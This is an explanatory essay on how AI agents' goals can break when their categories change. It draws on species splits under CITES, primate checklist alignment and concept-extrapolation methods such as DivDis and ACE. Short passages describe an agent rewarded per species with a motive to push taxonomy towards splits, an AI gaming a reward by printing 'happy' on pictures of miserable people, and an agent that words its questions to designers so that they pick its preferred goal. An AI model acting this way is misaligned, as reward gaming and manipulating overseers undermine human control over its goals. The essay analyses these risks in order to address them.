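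The studies of elephants, giraffes and tuatara are about human institutions, so applying them to artificial agents is an inference. An agent that earns 10 units per surviving species gains more from a taxonomic paper that splits the giraffe into four species than from saving two other species. If it can influence the taxonomy, it has a motive to do so. Its designers could remove most of that motive by basing its reward on measured differences among the animals, but they would still have to decide which differences matter.

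### Inflation or progress?

Splits are common enough for this to affect whole conservation budgets. In *The Impact of Species Concept on Biodiversity Studies* (2004), Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues compared published classifications of the same groups of organisms under a phylogenetic species concept (one based on ancestry) and under other concepts. The phylogenetic classifications had almost 50% more species. On average, each species had a smaller range and population, which makes it more likely to count as threatened. Agapow and colleagues estimated that widespread use of phylogenetic concepts would raise the cost of recovering all species on the US endangered list from $4.6 billion to $7.6 billion.

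The cost estimate is probably too high, because it relies on an average cost per species. Four species of giraffe don't need four times as many rangers if the same parks already protect them. The comparison of species numbers may also overstate the effect, since biologists are more likely to reclassify a group when they suspect it contains several species.

Nick Isaac, James Mallet and Georgina Mace named the trend in *Taxonomic inflation* (2004). They argued that species numbers were rising mostly because taxonomists were using a different species concept to promote known subspecies to species, and much less because they were discovering new ones. In a later example, the cattle and antelope family went from 143 species in a standard 2005 list to 279 in a 2011 revision. Isaac and colleagues thought a standard list might help but doubted it would solve the problem. Evolution produces populations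 at every stage of separation, so any list has to draw some arbitrary lines.

The ornithologist George Sangster tested the charge of inflation in *Increasing numbers of bird species result from taxonomic progress, not taxonomic inflation* (2009) by examining 747 proposals from 1950 to 2007 to change the rank of a bird. New data supported about 85 percent of the new species, whereas most should have come from applying a new concept to old data if Isaac and colleagues were right. The rise in numbers had also begun at least two decades before phylogenetic concepts appeared, and about 63 percent of the new species did not depend only on the criteria those concepts use.

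This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, at least for birds. But new data and a lower threshold can both contribute to a split. A taxonomist may discover a real difference in song or DNA that an earlier generation would have used to describe a subspecies. Calling the bird a species on that basis is still partly a choice. A plan that values species by number will treat the discovery and the choice the same way.

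William Morrison and colleagues reviewed cases of taxonomic change in *The impact of taxonomic change on conservation* (2009) and found no consistent effect on protection. When splitting had an effect, it tended to increase protection. The effects of taxonomic change were smallest for charismatic animals, which people protected under any name. That fits the tuatara, and it suggests that elephants and giraffes may gain less from their new status than conservationists hope. An obscure frog or beetle would gain more from a split and lose more from a merger. Even the apparent benefit of splitting is uncertain, because people often pay for taxonomic studies of animals they already want to protect.

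### How CITES fixes the meaning of a name

CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, has a formal way to stop new classifications from changing what it protects. Its Appendix I bans most international commercial trade in the species it lists, and Appendix II allows trade with permits. *Resolution Conf. 12.11 (Rev. CoP19)* acknowledges that biological names keep changing and ties the appendices to standard references, which are particular books, papers and checklists. A name in an appendix covers whatever the standard reference for that group includes under it. The conference of member countries, which meets every two or three years, decides whether to adopt changes to these names.

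The references can be very old. CITES still arranges birds into orders and families according to a 1975 work that puts vultures in the same order as falcons. For African elephants, it used the 1993 edition of a mammal checklist long after adopting the 2005 edition for mammals in general. A separate treaty on migratory species adopted the 2005 edition in 2008 and so recognised two species of African elephant. For 17 years, the two treaties assigned elephants in Gabon to different species.

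Before a name changes, officials apply a test, which CITES's *Taxonomy and nomenclature of African elephants (Loxodonta spp.)* (2023) breaks into three parts:

- Would the new name alter the scope of protection?
- Would it add species to the appendices or remove them?
- Would it keep the original intent of the listing?

If the new name would add species to a listing or remove them from it, members have to consider a formal proposal to amend the appendices. This separates naming the animals from deciding which ones to protect. In the terms used for artificial agents, CITES updates its ontology but keeps the extension of each listing (the set of animals it covers) fixed unless members vote to change it.

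Specialists' notes on the proposals for the 2025 conference (CITES, 2025) show why the separation is useful. One proposal concerned a group of deep-sea sharks. Researchers had discovered that the type specimen of *Centrophorus lusitanicus*, the preserved fish that determines which species the name refers to, belonged to another species. The name therefore became a redundant synonym for that species, and the sharks previously called *lusitanicus* needed two new names. A rule that followed the old name would have protected the wrong sharks.

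Merging species can also change what a listing covers. In 2022, CITES members adopted a classification that made the Barbary falcon part of the peregrine falcon. When Canada later proposed looser controls on trade in peregrines, the proposal also covered populations in North Africa and the Middle East formerly classified as Barbary falcons. Members rejected the proposal, but someone who had supported looser controls before the merger might not have wanted to extend them to those birds.

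### Elephants and giraffes in Samarkand

The conference met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025. By then, hardly anyone disputed that there were two species of African elephant, but members disagreed about how to list them in the appendices. Most populations were in Appendix I, while those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe were in Appendix II under special conditions. CITES's *Taxonomy and nomenclature of African elephants (Loxodonta spp.)* (2025) set out three options. Option A would name the savanna elephant and the forest elephant separately. Option B would name only their genus, *Loxodonta*. Option C would put the genus in Appendix I and name only the savanna elephant in Appendix II, for the four southern populations.

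All three options protected the same elephants to the same degree, but they differed in practice. Naming the genus might lead officials to think a permit could say just "*Loxodonta*", when it has to name the species. Naming each species separately would make the split obvious, but several West African countries worried that their officials would have to tell the two apart, which often requires a DNA test.

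A more accurate classification can make a protected animal harder to protect in court, because even a DNA test may not identify the species. Forest and savanna elephants interbred in the past in parts of central and east Africa, so the mitochondrial DNA used in the usual test is now mixed between them. A forensic expert told CITES that laboratories might be able to identify some ivory only as coming from an African elephant. In the United Kingdom, lawyers had already argued successfully that identifying a genus was not enough for a conviction, even where the law protected every species in it.

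Governments also welcomed the split for different reasons. Brazil thought it would help protect both elephants from poachers. Zimbabwe pointed out that savanna elephants in southern Africa were numerous and their populations stable, and argued that treating all African elephants alike ignored its successful management. The split therefore supported stricter protection in one part of the continent and more use of elephants in another.

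Members were still divided on 29 November. Harris, Botchwey and colleagues (2025), in *CITES CoP20 Highlights*, report that one observer wondered how countries could protect the elephants if they couldn't agree on the name. The chair asked the African countries with elephants to look for a compromise. They settled on option C, amended to name the four southern countries, and the conference adopted it on 4 December, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The conference also asked officials to find out whether the programme that monitors illegal killing could report trends for each species. Until then the programme had combined the species, and if it simply switched to separate figures, nobody could compare the new trends with the old ones.

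At the same conference, South Africa proposed removing the giraffes of eight southern African countries from Appendix II, arguing that scientists now recognised them as a separate species, the southern giraffe. But CITES had not adopted the new classification, so its specialists said that members had to read the proposal as covering eight countries' populations of the single giraffe species in the 2005 checklist.

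Reading it as a proposal about the southern giraffe would have raised another problem, because researchers disagreed about where that species lives. Malawi was one of the eight countries. A 2018 study assigned its giraffes to the Masai species, a 2021 study assigned them to the southern species, and a 2024 study assigned them to neither. Whether a rule releasing "the southern giraffe" from trade controls covered Malawi's animals would have depended on which study officials used.

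In a secret ballot, 49 members supported the proposal, 48 opposed it and 38 abstained, so it fell short of the 65 votes it needed, two-thirds of those cast for or against. Opponents mainly said that the change would make enforcement difficult. When members raised concerns about the classification, a specialist on animal names for the treaty said that the treaty's Animals Committee would work on updating the giraffe's names. The four species may therefore enter the treaty later.

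Fixed references delay the adoption of new classifications, but the delay did less harm here than it might seem. The old name for the African elephant covered both species, so forest elephants moved from Appendix II to Appendix I with the others in 1989, long before CITES recognised them as a species. Because CITES kept the giraffe's old name, a new classification could not remove protection by itself, and members could still vote on the southern populations. Delay is more dangerous when protection depends on a threat grade, because forest elephants assessed together with savanna elephants may look safer than they are.

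### Who should keep the list?

CITES can choose a reference only from what taxonomists publish, and they often publish competing lists. In *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation* (2017), the conservation biologist Stephen Garnett and the taxonomist Les Christidis complained that anyone could split or merge species without oversight, although laws and budgets depended on the result. They wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences, a federation of scientific bodies, to set up a system in which committees would agree on standards for recognising species in each group of complex organisms and settle disputes.

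Many taxonomists were appalled, and the herpetologist Scott Thomson and well over a hundred others replied in *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* (2018). They argued that a species is a scientific hypothesis, which researchers must be free to propose, test and reject. A committee could not settle it by decree, just as it could not settle a question in physics. They wrote that names change because biologists learn more about organisms, and that lawmakers should adapt to this instead of asking scientists to stop.

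Thomson and colleagues were right that no committee can decide whether two populations of giraffe have exchanged genes. The other side was also right that a customs officer needs a single list, which someone has to choose.

Garnett, Christidis and Thomson then worked on a compromise with a group that included a specialist who advises CITES on animal names. *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (2020) sets out ten principles. The list should be based on science and free of non-taxonomic considerations, so its keepers may not refuse a split because it would be expensive. Its governance must not limit academic freedom, so taxonomists can publish classifications that the keepers reject. Decisions should be open to inspection. The criteria for a species may differ between groups of organisms but should be consistent where possible. The keepers should archive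 each version of the list to balance accuracy against stability.

Birds are a test of whether this can work, because several organisations had long published competing world lists. In 2025, they produced a single consensus checklist, AviList. CITES members asked their animal specialists to consider it while preparing a replacement for the treaty's old bird references. Taxonomists can keep disputing AviList's decisions while everyone else uses the same version.

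The designers of an artificial agent could borrow this arrangement, though it was meant for people. The agent would update its picture of the world as soon as the evidence changed, and use that picture to make predictions. Its instructions would refer to a dated list that only an outside body could replace. If the agent learned that giraffes were four species, it could immediately plan for the needs of each, but it couldn't quadruple the value it placed on giraffes or drop the southern giraffe from its duties. It would report the discovery and wait for the outside body to decide whether to replace the list.

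The principles' bar on non-taxonomic considerations also limits what the people who keep a species list can decide. They can say that there are four giraffe species, but someone else must decide how much each one is worth and how to divide money that a donor gave for "the giraffe" in 2019. That person needs the archived 2019 list and a record of how its names relate to the ones in use today.

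## Primate checklists: matching old categories to new ones

Suppose a donor gave money in 1993 to protect the grey mouse lemur, *Microcebus murinus*, a small primate from Madagascar. That year the primatologist Colin Groves listed it in *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard checklist. In his 2005 edition, the same name covers fewer animals because he had moved some of them into two other species. A trustee who used the 2005 definition to decide which animals to spend the money on would leave out some that the donor had paid to protect.

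Databases have the same problem. *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 2015 search for *Microcebus murinus* in a global database of biological records returned about 540 results, dated from 1883 to 2011. Readers can't tell from the name alone which records use it in the wide sense of 1993 and which in the narrow sense of 2005.

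### Five relations between categories

A taxonomic concept is a name together with the source that fixes which organisms it covers. Biologists write "*Microcebus murinus* sec. Groves 1993", where "sec." is short for the Latin *secundum*, "according to". The 1993 and 2005 versions are then two concepts that happen to share a name. To record how two concepts are related, taxonomists choose from five relations:

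| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both cover the same animals. | *Microcebus coquereli* (1993) and *Mirza coquereli* (2005) |
| Includes | The first covers all of the second and more besides. | *Microcebus murinus* (1993) and *Microcebus murinus* (2005) |
| Included in | The second covers all of the first and more besides. | *Microcebus myoxinus* (2005) and *Microcebus murinus* (1993) |
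| Overlaps | They share some animals, and each also covers some that the other doesn't. | The monkey family Cebidae (1993) and Cebidae (2005) |
| Disjoint | They share no animals. | *Microcebus sambiranensis* (2005) and *Microcebus murinus* (1993) |

Exactly one of these five relations holds between any two concepts that each cover at least one animal. An expert who isn't sure which one holds can list the possibilities, for example "same or includes". *Euler/X* (2014), which describes a program for reasoning about such relations, counts 31 possible statements (2⁵ − 1, because the expert has to name at least one relation). Even an expert who knows nothing else about two concepts that share a species name can usually rule out "disjoint", because both contain the type specimen that anchors the name.

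### Matching two lists of primates

Franz and colleagues used the program to match all the primates in Groves's two editions. The 1993 edition has 317 concepts, including genera and families as well as 233 species. The 2005 edition has 483, of which 376 are species. That makes 317 × 483 = 153,111 pairs. The researchers entered 402 relations, mostly between species, and the program worked out the rest.

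It assumes that every concept covers at least one animal, that two groups belonging directly to the same larger group share no animals, and that a larger group covers exactly the animals its subgroups cover.

The genus *Microcebus* shows how the reasoning works. In 1993 it included the species *coquereli*, which Groves had put in a separate genus by 2005, so the old genus covers animals that the new one doesn't. The new genus contains four species based on specimens that weren't available for the 1993 edition. The researchers entered these as disjoint from the old genus, so the new genus also covers animals that the old one doesn't. Both cover *Microcebus murinus* in the narrow sense. The program can therefore infer that the two genera overlap, although nobody entered that relation. For this small part of the list, it derived 44 relations from nine. It can also detect contradictions among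 the entries, but people have to correct them.

Of the 281 groups with the same name and rank in both editions, 203 (72 percent) covered the same animals. Another 62 had become narrower, 13 had become wider, and three only partly overlapped with the old groups. Among species alone, 151 of 207 (73 percent) covered the same animals. Franz and colleagues describe nearly one name in three as unreliable, but they also count 19 groups that changed names while covering the same animals.

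These figures come from two editions by one author, who meant the second to follow on from the first. Checklists by rival authors might match less well. The relations also depend on judgement, because Franz and colleagues didn't write either checklist and had to interpret Groves's entries. They stress that other experts might match the concepts differently. An agent that used their map would be relying on their interpretation, though it could trace each conclusion back to the relations they entered.

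The map makes it easy to translate records from 2005 into the terms of 1993, because every grey mouse lemur in the narrow sense is also one in the wide sense. Translating records from 1993 into the terms of 2005 takes more information, such as where someone caught the animal.

The 2005 edition has 143 more species than the 1993 edition. Franz and colleagues attribute 119 of these to new boundaries among animals that biologists already knew, and 24 to newly collected specimens. Because of those 24, in their map the primates of 2005 are a larger group than the primates of 1993. They admit this is odd, since Groves would surely have recognised a new mouse lemur as a primate if someone had shown him one in 1993. If he had defined primates by a feature, such as the structure of the bony floor of the middle ear, the group could have stayed the same while its list of known members grew.

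An agent told in 1993 to protect "all primates" would need to know whether its designers meant the species on a fixed list or any animal with certain features. Only the second reading would cover the 24 new species, and most people giving that instruction would probably want them included.

### AviList and the great egret

A single agreed list, such as the bird checklist AviList, reduces the need for matching. According to the paper that introduced it, *AviList*, the list recognises 11,131 species and resolves more than 1,000 disagreements about species between earlier lists. Two of the three main world lists have stopped making independent changes. The third belongs to BirdLife International, whose data include the threat grades for birds. In June 2026, AviList released a corrected edition that matched BirdLife's latest classification to its own, so that each grade would go with the right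 bird (AviList 2026).

A shared list still changes, and AviList plans a new version every year. eBird (2025), a database of bird sightings whose classification nearly matches AviList's, gained 40 species through splits and lost 18 through mergers in its 2025 update.

Other organisations can also disagree with the consensus. On 20 October 2026, the American Ornithological Society, whose committee advises AviList on North American birds, split the great egret, *Ardea alba*. The society's *Split Decisions, With a First for Guatemala* (2026) explains that the American birds became a separate species, *Ardea egretta*, so *Ardea alba* on the society's list now covers only the Old World birds. AviList's edition of the same day still lists one species because its editors are waiting until someone resolves the classification of the Old World egrets, according to Birdfolio's *American Egret* (2026).

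A machine told to protect *Ardea alba* in Florida would therefore have many birds to protect under one current list and none under the other, unless its instructions named a dated list.

### What the old value fixes

A map between categories doesn't settle what the new categories are worth. Where two concepts cover the same animals, the value can carry over even if the name has changed. For a split, one can use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which Demski discusses in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. If A divides into B and C, the value of A is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given A:

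V(A) = P(B | A) × V(B) + P(C | A) × V(C)

Suppose an agent gives a value of 10 to saving one grey mouse lemur. Biologists then divide the species into a common one, with 70 percent of the animals, and a rare one, with 30 percent. Let a be the value of saving a common lemur and b the value of saving a rare one. If a lemur of the old, undivided species is still worth 10 on average, then

0.7a + 0.3b = 10

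Many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Value of a common lemur | Value of a rare lemur | Value of saving ten at random | Value of saving ten rare ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 17 | 100 | 170 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 100 | 333 |
| 14.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Someone who had only seen the agent save lemurs at random couldn't tell which row described its values. The rows lead to different choices once the agent can help one species without the other, which the biologists' discovery may enable it to do. De Blanc's map would give the first row, since it assigns equal utility to both parts of a split. Jeffrey's rule allows that row but doesn't require it.

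A small part of a split category can gain a lot of value while the rest loses little. In the frog example, suppose each of the 10,300 frogs was worth 1 before the split. The agent could raise each of the 300 mountain frogs to 10 and keep the average at 1 by lowering each of the 10,000 lowland frogs to 0.73.

Jeffrey's rule applies to an agent's values at a single time, so it doesn't require the old category to keep its value after a split. Holding the average at 10 is a further assumption. It is a sensible default when biologists have only introduced a finer distinction, and it avoids the sudden jumps that come from giving every species a fixed value. But a discovery about the animals can be a good reason to raise the average, as it could be for the giraffes.

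Mergers leave less to decide. Four species of night monkey in Groves's 1993 edition became two in 2005. If an agent had valued the monkeys of one old species at 10 each and those of another, equally common species at 4, the average monkey in the merged species would be worth 7. That is the equation's only solution, but an agent that forgot the old distinction could no longer prefer a plan that saved the monkeys it had valued more.

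The average also depends on how common each kind is. If the more valuable monkeys fell to a quarter of the total, the average would drop to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, although no individual monkey had become less valuable. An agent can avoid this by keeping the old categories as subdivisions of the new one, provided it can still tell the monkeys apart. It should stop valuing them differently only if it did so because they were separate species.

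Where two categories overlap, the agent can first divide them into regions that don't. For the two versions of *Microcebus*, there are three regions: the animals in both genera, the species *coquereli*, which is only in the old one, and the newly described species, which are only in the new one. Call the average values of an animal in these regions s, c and x. Suppose the shared animals make up 90 percent of the old genus and 80 percent of the new one, and an animal from the old genus is worth 10 on average. Then

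0.9s + 0.1c = 10

V(new genus) = 0.8s + 0.2x

If s and c are both 10, an animal from the new genus is worth 8 + 0.2x on average, which is 10 if the newly described animals are as valuable as the others and 8 if they are worth nothing. The old value constrains s and c jointly but not x, because the newly described species don't overlap with anything the agent valued before.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

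Decision theorists have studied a similar problem about probabilities. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent's prior covers every possibility the agent will ever consider. But real agents sometimes think of new possibilities. Philosophers call this growth in awareness.

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) explains two forms of awareness growth with an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone wonders whether tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and whether hot or cold. If she realises that it could also be humid or not humid, each old possibility divides in two, which is a refinement. If she realises that it could be misty, and mist excludes the other four, she has added a possibility outside the old ones, which is an expansion. Groves's 119 redrawn species resemble refinements, and the 24 based on new specimens resemble expansions.

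The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of something new, the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay in the same proportion to one another. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives this as a formula for any two old events E and F, where P₀ is the probability before the change and P₁ the probability after it:

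P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

Suppose the forecaster had given cold rain a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1. If she now gives mist 0.2, every other probability has to shrink by a fifth. Cold rain falls to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08, so rain is still four times as likely as snow. In a refinement, the old probabilities don't change, and she only has to divide each of them between humid and dry weather. As with Jeffrey's rule, the fixed total doesn't determine how to divide it.

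*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to someone who draws objects one at a time and sometimes draws a new kind, much as a field biologist might. Drawing a new kind leaves the relative likelihoods of the known kinds unchanged.

### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are. Suppose a ranger thinks it equally likely that a missing lemur starved or that a poacher took it. It then occurs to her that someone may have built a road into the forest. A road would make poaching more likely, so she may reasonably stop treating the two explanations as equally likely. Steele and Stefánsson therefore keep the rule for two old possibilities only if the new one excludes both, or if supposing it true would leave their relative probability unchanged.

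Mahtani argues that this restriction isn't enough, using two examples with the same structure. In one, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each of being the singer. Since Bob is the only tenant he has thought of, he also gives 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then he realises that there might be another tenant. Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equally likely, so the other tenant must get zero. The restricted rule avoids this because it keeps only Bob and the landlord equal, which allows, for example, 0.4 for each of them and 0.2 for the other tenant.

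In the second example, someone believes that the tails side of a fair coin always shows a lion, so he gives heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. He then learns that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. As before, the restricted rule keeps heads and the lion equally probable. If he gives Stonehenge 0.2, heads gets only 0.4, and he must believe that a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of landing tails. Heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come from the lion's.

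The old probabilities are the same in both examples, but the right responses differ, so no rule based on those probabilities alone can be right in both. Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest on his first visit to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished.

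Philosophers disagree about how to respond. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the change in what an agent is aware of from the later choice of probabilities, and argues that a theory has to explain the change in awareness before it can give a rule for choosing probabilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism and treats all growth in awareness as refinement, in which an agent learns to make finer distinctions. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, thinks no one has yet given a satisfactory account of how probabilities should change.

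Taxonomic relations can supply some of the missing information, although neither Franz and colleagues nor Mahtani makes this connection. Suppose a reserve lists 500 ring-tailed lemurs and 500 grey mouse lemurs, and biologists then recognise a new species of mouse lemur with 100 members. The reserve may have already counted these animals as grey mouse lemurs, or they may come from a valley that nobody had surveyed.

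| | Before | 100 reclassified | 100 found in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-tailed lemurs | 50% | 50% | 45.5% |
| Grey mouse lemurs | 50% | 40% | 45.5% |
| New mouse lemurs | – | 10% | 9.1% |
| All mouse lemurs | 50% | 50% | 54.5% |

The reclassified lemurs take their share from the grey mouse lemurs. When the new species is the one from the valley, the two old species keep equal shares and the total share of mouse lemurs rises. An agent can tell which calculation to use if the new species is recorded as "included in" the old one or "disjoint" from it.

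The same record matters for an agent's values. If the old species included the new one, the agent already valued the new species' members as grey mouse lemurs and has to decide how to divide that value. If the two species did not overlap, the agent may never have valued the new species' members. But someone has to establish the relation first, and an agent that merely thinks of a new possibility, as Bob's guest did, may have no such record.

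### Values without complete worlds

Demski goes further and questions whether an agent's values should depend on a complete description of the world at all. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, in which a utility function is a computable rule that applies to complete physical configurations of the universe. An agent with such a function would have to identify lemurs from arrangements of quarks in order to value them, so new physics would cause the same problem as it did for the diamond machine.

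Demski starts from what the agent can think about. In the theory of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "a grey mouse lemur survives the winter", which it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Jeffrey's averaging rule keeps the values consistent, and no event has to be detailed enough to describe a whole world. Lemurs and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from its experience.

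He also argues that computing the value of a whole world can be impossible even when an agent can easily value its prospects. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes and −10 if it never does. A program that searched an endless history for a press would never finish if there wasn't one. But the agent can still assign probabilities, such as 0.5 to pressing the button today, 0.3 to pressing it later and 0.2 to never pressing it. Its prospects are then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the day passes without a press, the probability of "never" rises to 0.4 and the value falls to 2.

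This approach suits the lemur example. An agent could assign a utility of 10 to a grey mouse lemur's survival without knowing what lemurs are made of or how biologists will later divide them. When it learned that biologists had split the category, it could add two finer events and keep the old one. Designers wouldn't have to choose a utility for every possible physics in advance.

Kosoy, in a review appearing with *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, agrees that tying values to microscopic physics is a mistake. But she thinks Demski only hints at a solution, because he doesn't explain what language the events are in or how observations should change the events' values. She also doubts that agents need values that no program can compute. She argues that a different mathematical framework, which she admits has its own drawbacks, can handle changes of ontology while keeping utility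 functions.

Her objection about language is serious because an agent can keep the event "a grey mouse lemur survives" after a change of theory only if it can still recognise such lemurs in its new model. Franz and colleagues had experts read both checklists and enter 402 relations by hand. An agent that replaced its own categories would need an equivalent of those experts, and it would still have to choose how to divide the 10 between the common lemurs and the rare ones.

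## Trained networks: when features that went together come apart

Neural networks learn categories from examples, usually without experts to record how an old category relates to a new one. Suppose designers train a network to recognise happy people in photographs. In the training set, every smiling face has "happy" printed on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The designers then show the network a smiling face with "sad" printed on it. Classifying by expression and classifying by the printed word would have worked equally well in training, but they now give opposite answers.

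Stuart Armstrong discusses this example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his version, an AI is rewarded for happy pictures and later gains the ability to change the text on them. If its goal is tied to the text, it can print "happy" on pictures of miserable people. Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the features or concepts behind a goal break down as the agent's world-model changes. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the changed world-model. For a value concept, this is much the same as rebinding.

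He puts these cases on a continuum. At one end, a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. At the other end are changes in physics, where an old concept may have more than one successor. The old concept of temperature has at least two: the quantity physicists define using energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold.

Calling the mismatched photograph an ontological crisis is a stretch. The network may have exactly the same features after seeing it as before, so its surroundings have changed but its ontology hasn't. De Blanc's robot, by contrast, replaced its model of the corridor. The difference matters to designers who want to prevent trouble, since they would monitor the network's surroundings but restrict changes to the robot's model. It matters less once the trouble has begun, because in both cases the old examples no longer determine what the agent should do.

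This can happen with real data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A network trained on those images can learn to detect the drain, and then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

### How many rules fit the labels

The photographs seem to allow two rules, but at least four fit the training set:

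| Rule | Smiling face, "sad" | Unsmiling face, "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the face | Happy | Sad |
| Read the word | Sad | Happy |
| Happy if either sign is present | Happy | Happy |
| Happy only if both signs are present | Sad | Sad |

A person can identify a single rule by labeling one mismatched picture of each type, but labeling only one of those pictures leaves two possible rules.

Armstrong's simplest example has far more candidates. Each picture contains two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones have the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, also separates the two classes. If we cut each picture into eight pieces, each of which could come from a zero or a one, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible pictures. The training set labels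 two of them. The other 254 could each have either label, so 2²⁵⁴ rules fit the training set perfectly, though nearly all of them are absurd.

Unlabelled pictures can help narrow the list. If many new pictures have a zero above a one, the network can learn that the two digits vary separately while the pieces of each digit stay together. If the new pictures instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features become worth considering. Armstrong says he learned this from practical work on image classification. But unlabelled pictures can't show whether the label was about the top digit or the bottom one.

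Sometimes the candidate rules form a continuous range instead of a list. Lee and colleagues labelled points only in the upper left and lower right quarters of a plane. A vertical line, a horizontal line and every slanted line between them can separate these points. When the researchers trained a network to find 20 different straight-line rules, the rules spread across this whole range.

### Training a network to disagree with itself

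Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several "heads", or output units, that each give an answer. All the heads must fit the labelled examples. On the unlabelled examples, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Rewarding only disagreement could produce two heads that depend on the same feature, such as the face, but give opposite answers.

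A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most. The head that matches those labels best becomes the classifier.

In one test, all the labelled pictures showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as waterbirds on land. DivDis scored 82.4 percent with two heads. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way scored 34.8 percent together, and using the extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0 percent. Asking a person therefore helped little unless training had first produced a good candidate.

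DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity photographs in which the misleading feature was only partly correlated with the label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55 percent, whether or not the researchers could use that group's accuracy for tuning. A rival method reached 81 percent with that information and 41 percent without it.

Independence is also the wrong target if the features rarely conflict. Suppose half the new photographs show smiling faces, and the face and the word conflict in only 10 percent of them. Two independent heads that each call half the pictures happy will disagree on 50 percent, so training for independence pushes them to disagree about many pictures in which the face and word agree. *Agree to Disagree* describes another method, D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on the new data. This suits new data in which the features conflict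 in every picture. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* finds that such methods are highly sensitive to how the data are distributed.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) try to fix this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, needs only a lower limit on the mix rate, which is the proportion of new examples on which the concepts conflict. With 1,000 new photographs and a lower limit of 10 percent, ACE finds the 50 that the heads are closest to labelling "happy, sad" and the 50 they are closest to labelling "sad, happy". It trains the heads to disagree more confidently about those 100 and doesn't push them to disagree about the other 900.

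Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six sets of images or text at five mix rates from 10 to 100 percent. With its limit at 10 percent, ACE did best when the true rate was 10 percent, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With its limit at 50 percent, it did best at rates of 50 percent or more and poorly at lower ones. DivDis did best at 50 percent and D-BAT at 100. ACE is more flexible than the other methods, but its users still need a reasonable guess about how often the features will conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the training error on new data can help with this guess.

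These scores measure whether the heads found both concepts, and the researchers used the true labels to match each head to a concept. In practice, someone has to choose the right head. All three methods also need new examples before the network relies on its answer, and an agent that is the first to print "happy" on a sad face has none.

### Deciding when to ask

An agent with several candidate goals doesn't have to ask about every conflict. Armstrong has proposed a measure of how much the conflict matters. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r fits the labelled examples well and is simple. Let m(r) be the highest average score the agent could achieve on r if it pursued r alone. The measure is

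Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term is calculated as if the agent could pursue each candidate separately, and the second is calculated using a single plan for the weighted mixture. If one plan is best for every candidate, the difference is zero.

In the frog example, the goal could mean that some frogs of the old species survive or that both new species survive. Plan A scored 99.1 percent on the first reading and 9.9 percent on the second, while plan B scored 98 and 72 percent. An agent that knew which reading was right would choose plan A for the first and plan B for the second, averaging (99.1 + 72) / 2 = 85.55 percent with the readings weighted equally. Plan B alone averages 85 percent, so an agent that chose it without knowing which reading was right would lose only 0.55 points on average.

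If the first reading instead counts only the lowland frogs, plan A scores 99 percent on it and plan B scores 90. The best scores for each reading average 85.5 percent, while plan B averages 81, so the difference rises to 4.5 points. Asking the designers would then be much more useful.

The measure requires a common scale for the candidates. If one reading counted frogs and the other gave 1 point for saving both species, the first would dominate the sum because there are thousands of frogs. Someone has to decide how much a success on one reading is worth in terms of the other, and the labelled examples may not contain that information.

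Asking people also becomes less reliable as the agent gets better at predicting them. If the agent knows that one wording of a question will lead people to choose the face and another will lead them to choose the word, it effectively chooses its own goal when it chooses the wording. Armstrong suggests teaching the agent to recognise manipulative questions from labelled examples, but "manipulative" is also a learned concept and could splinter in the same way as "happy".

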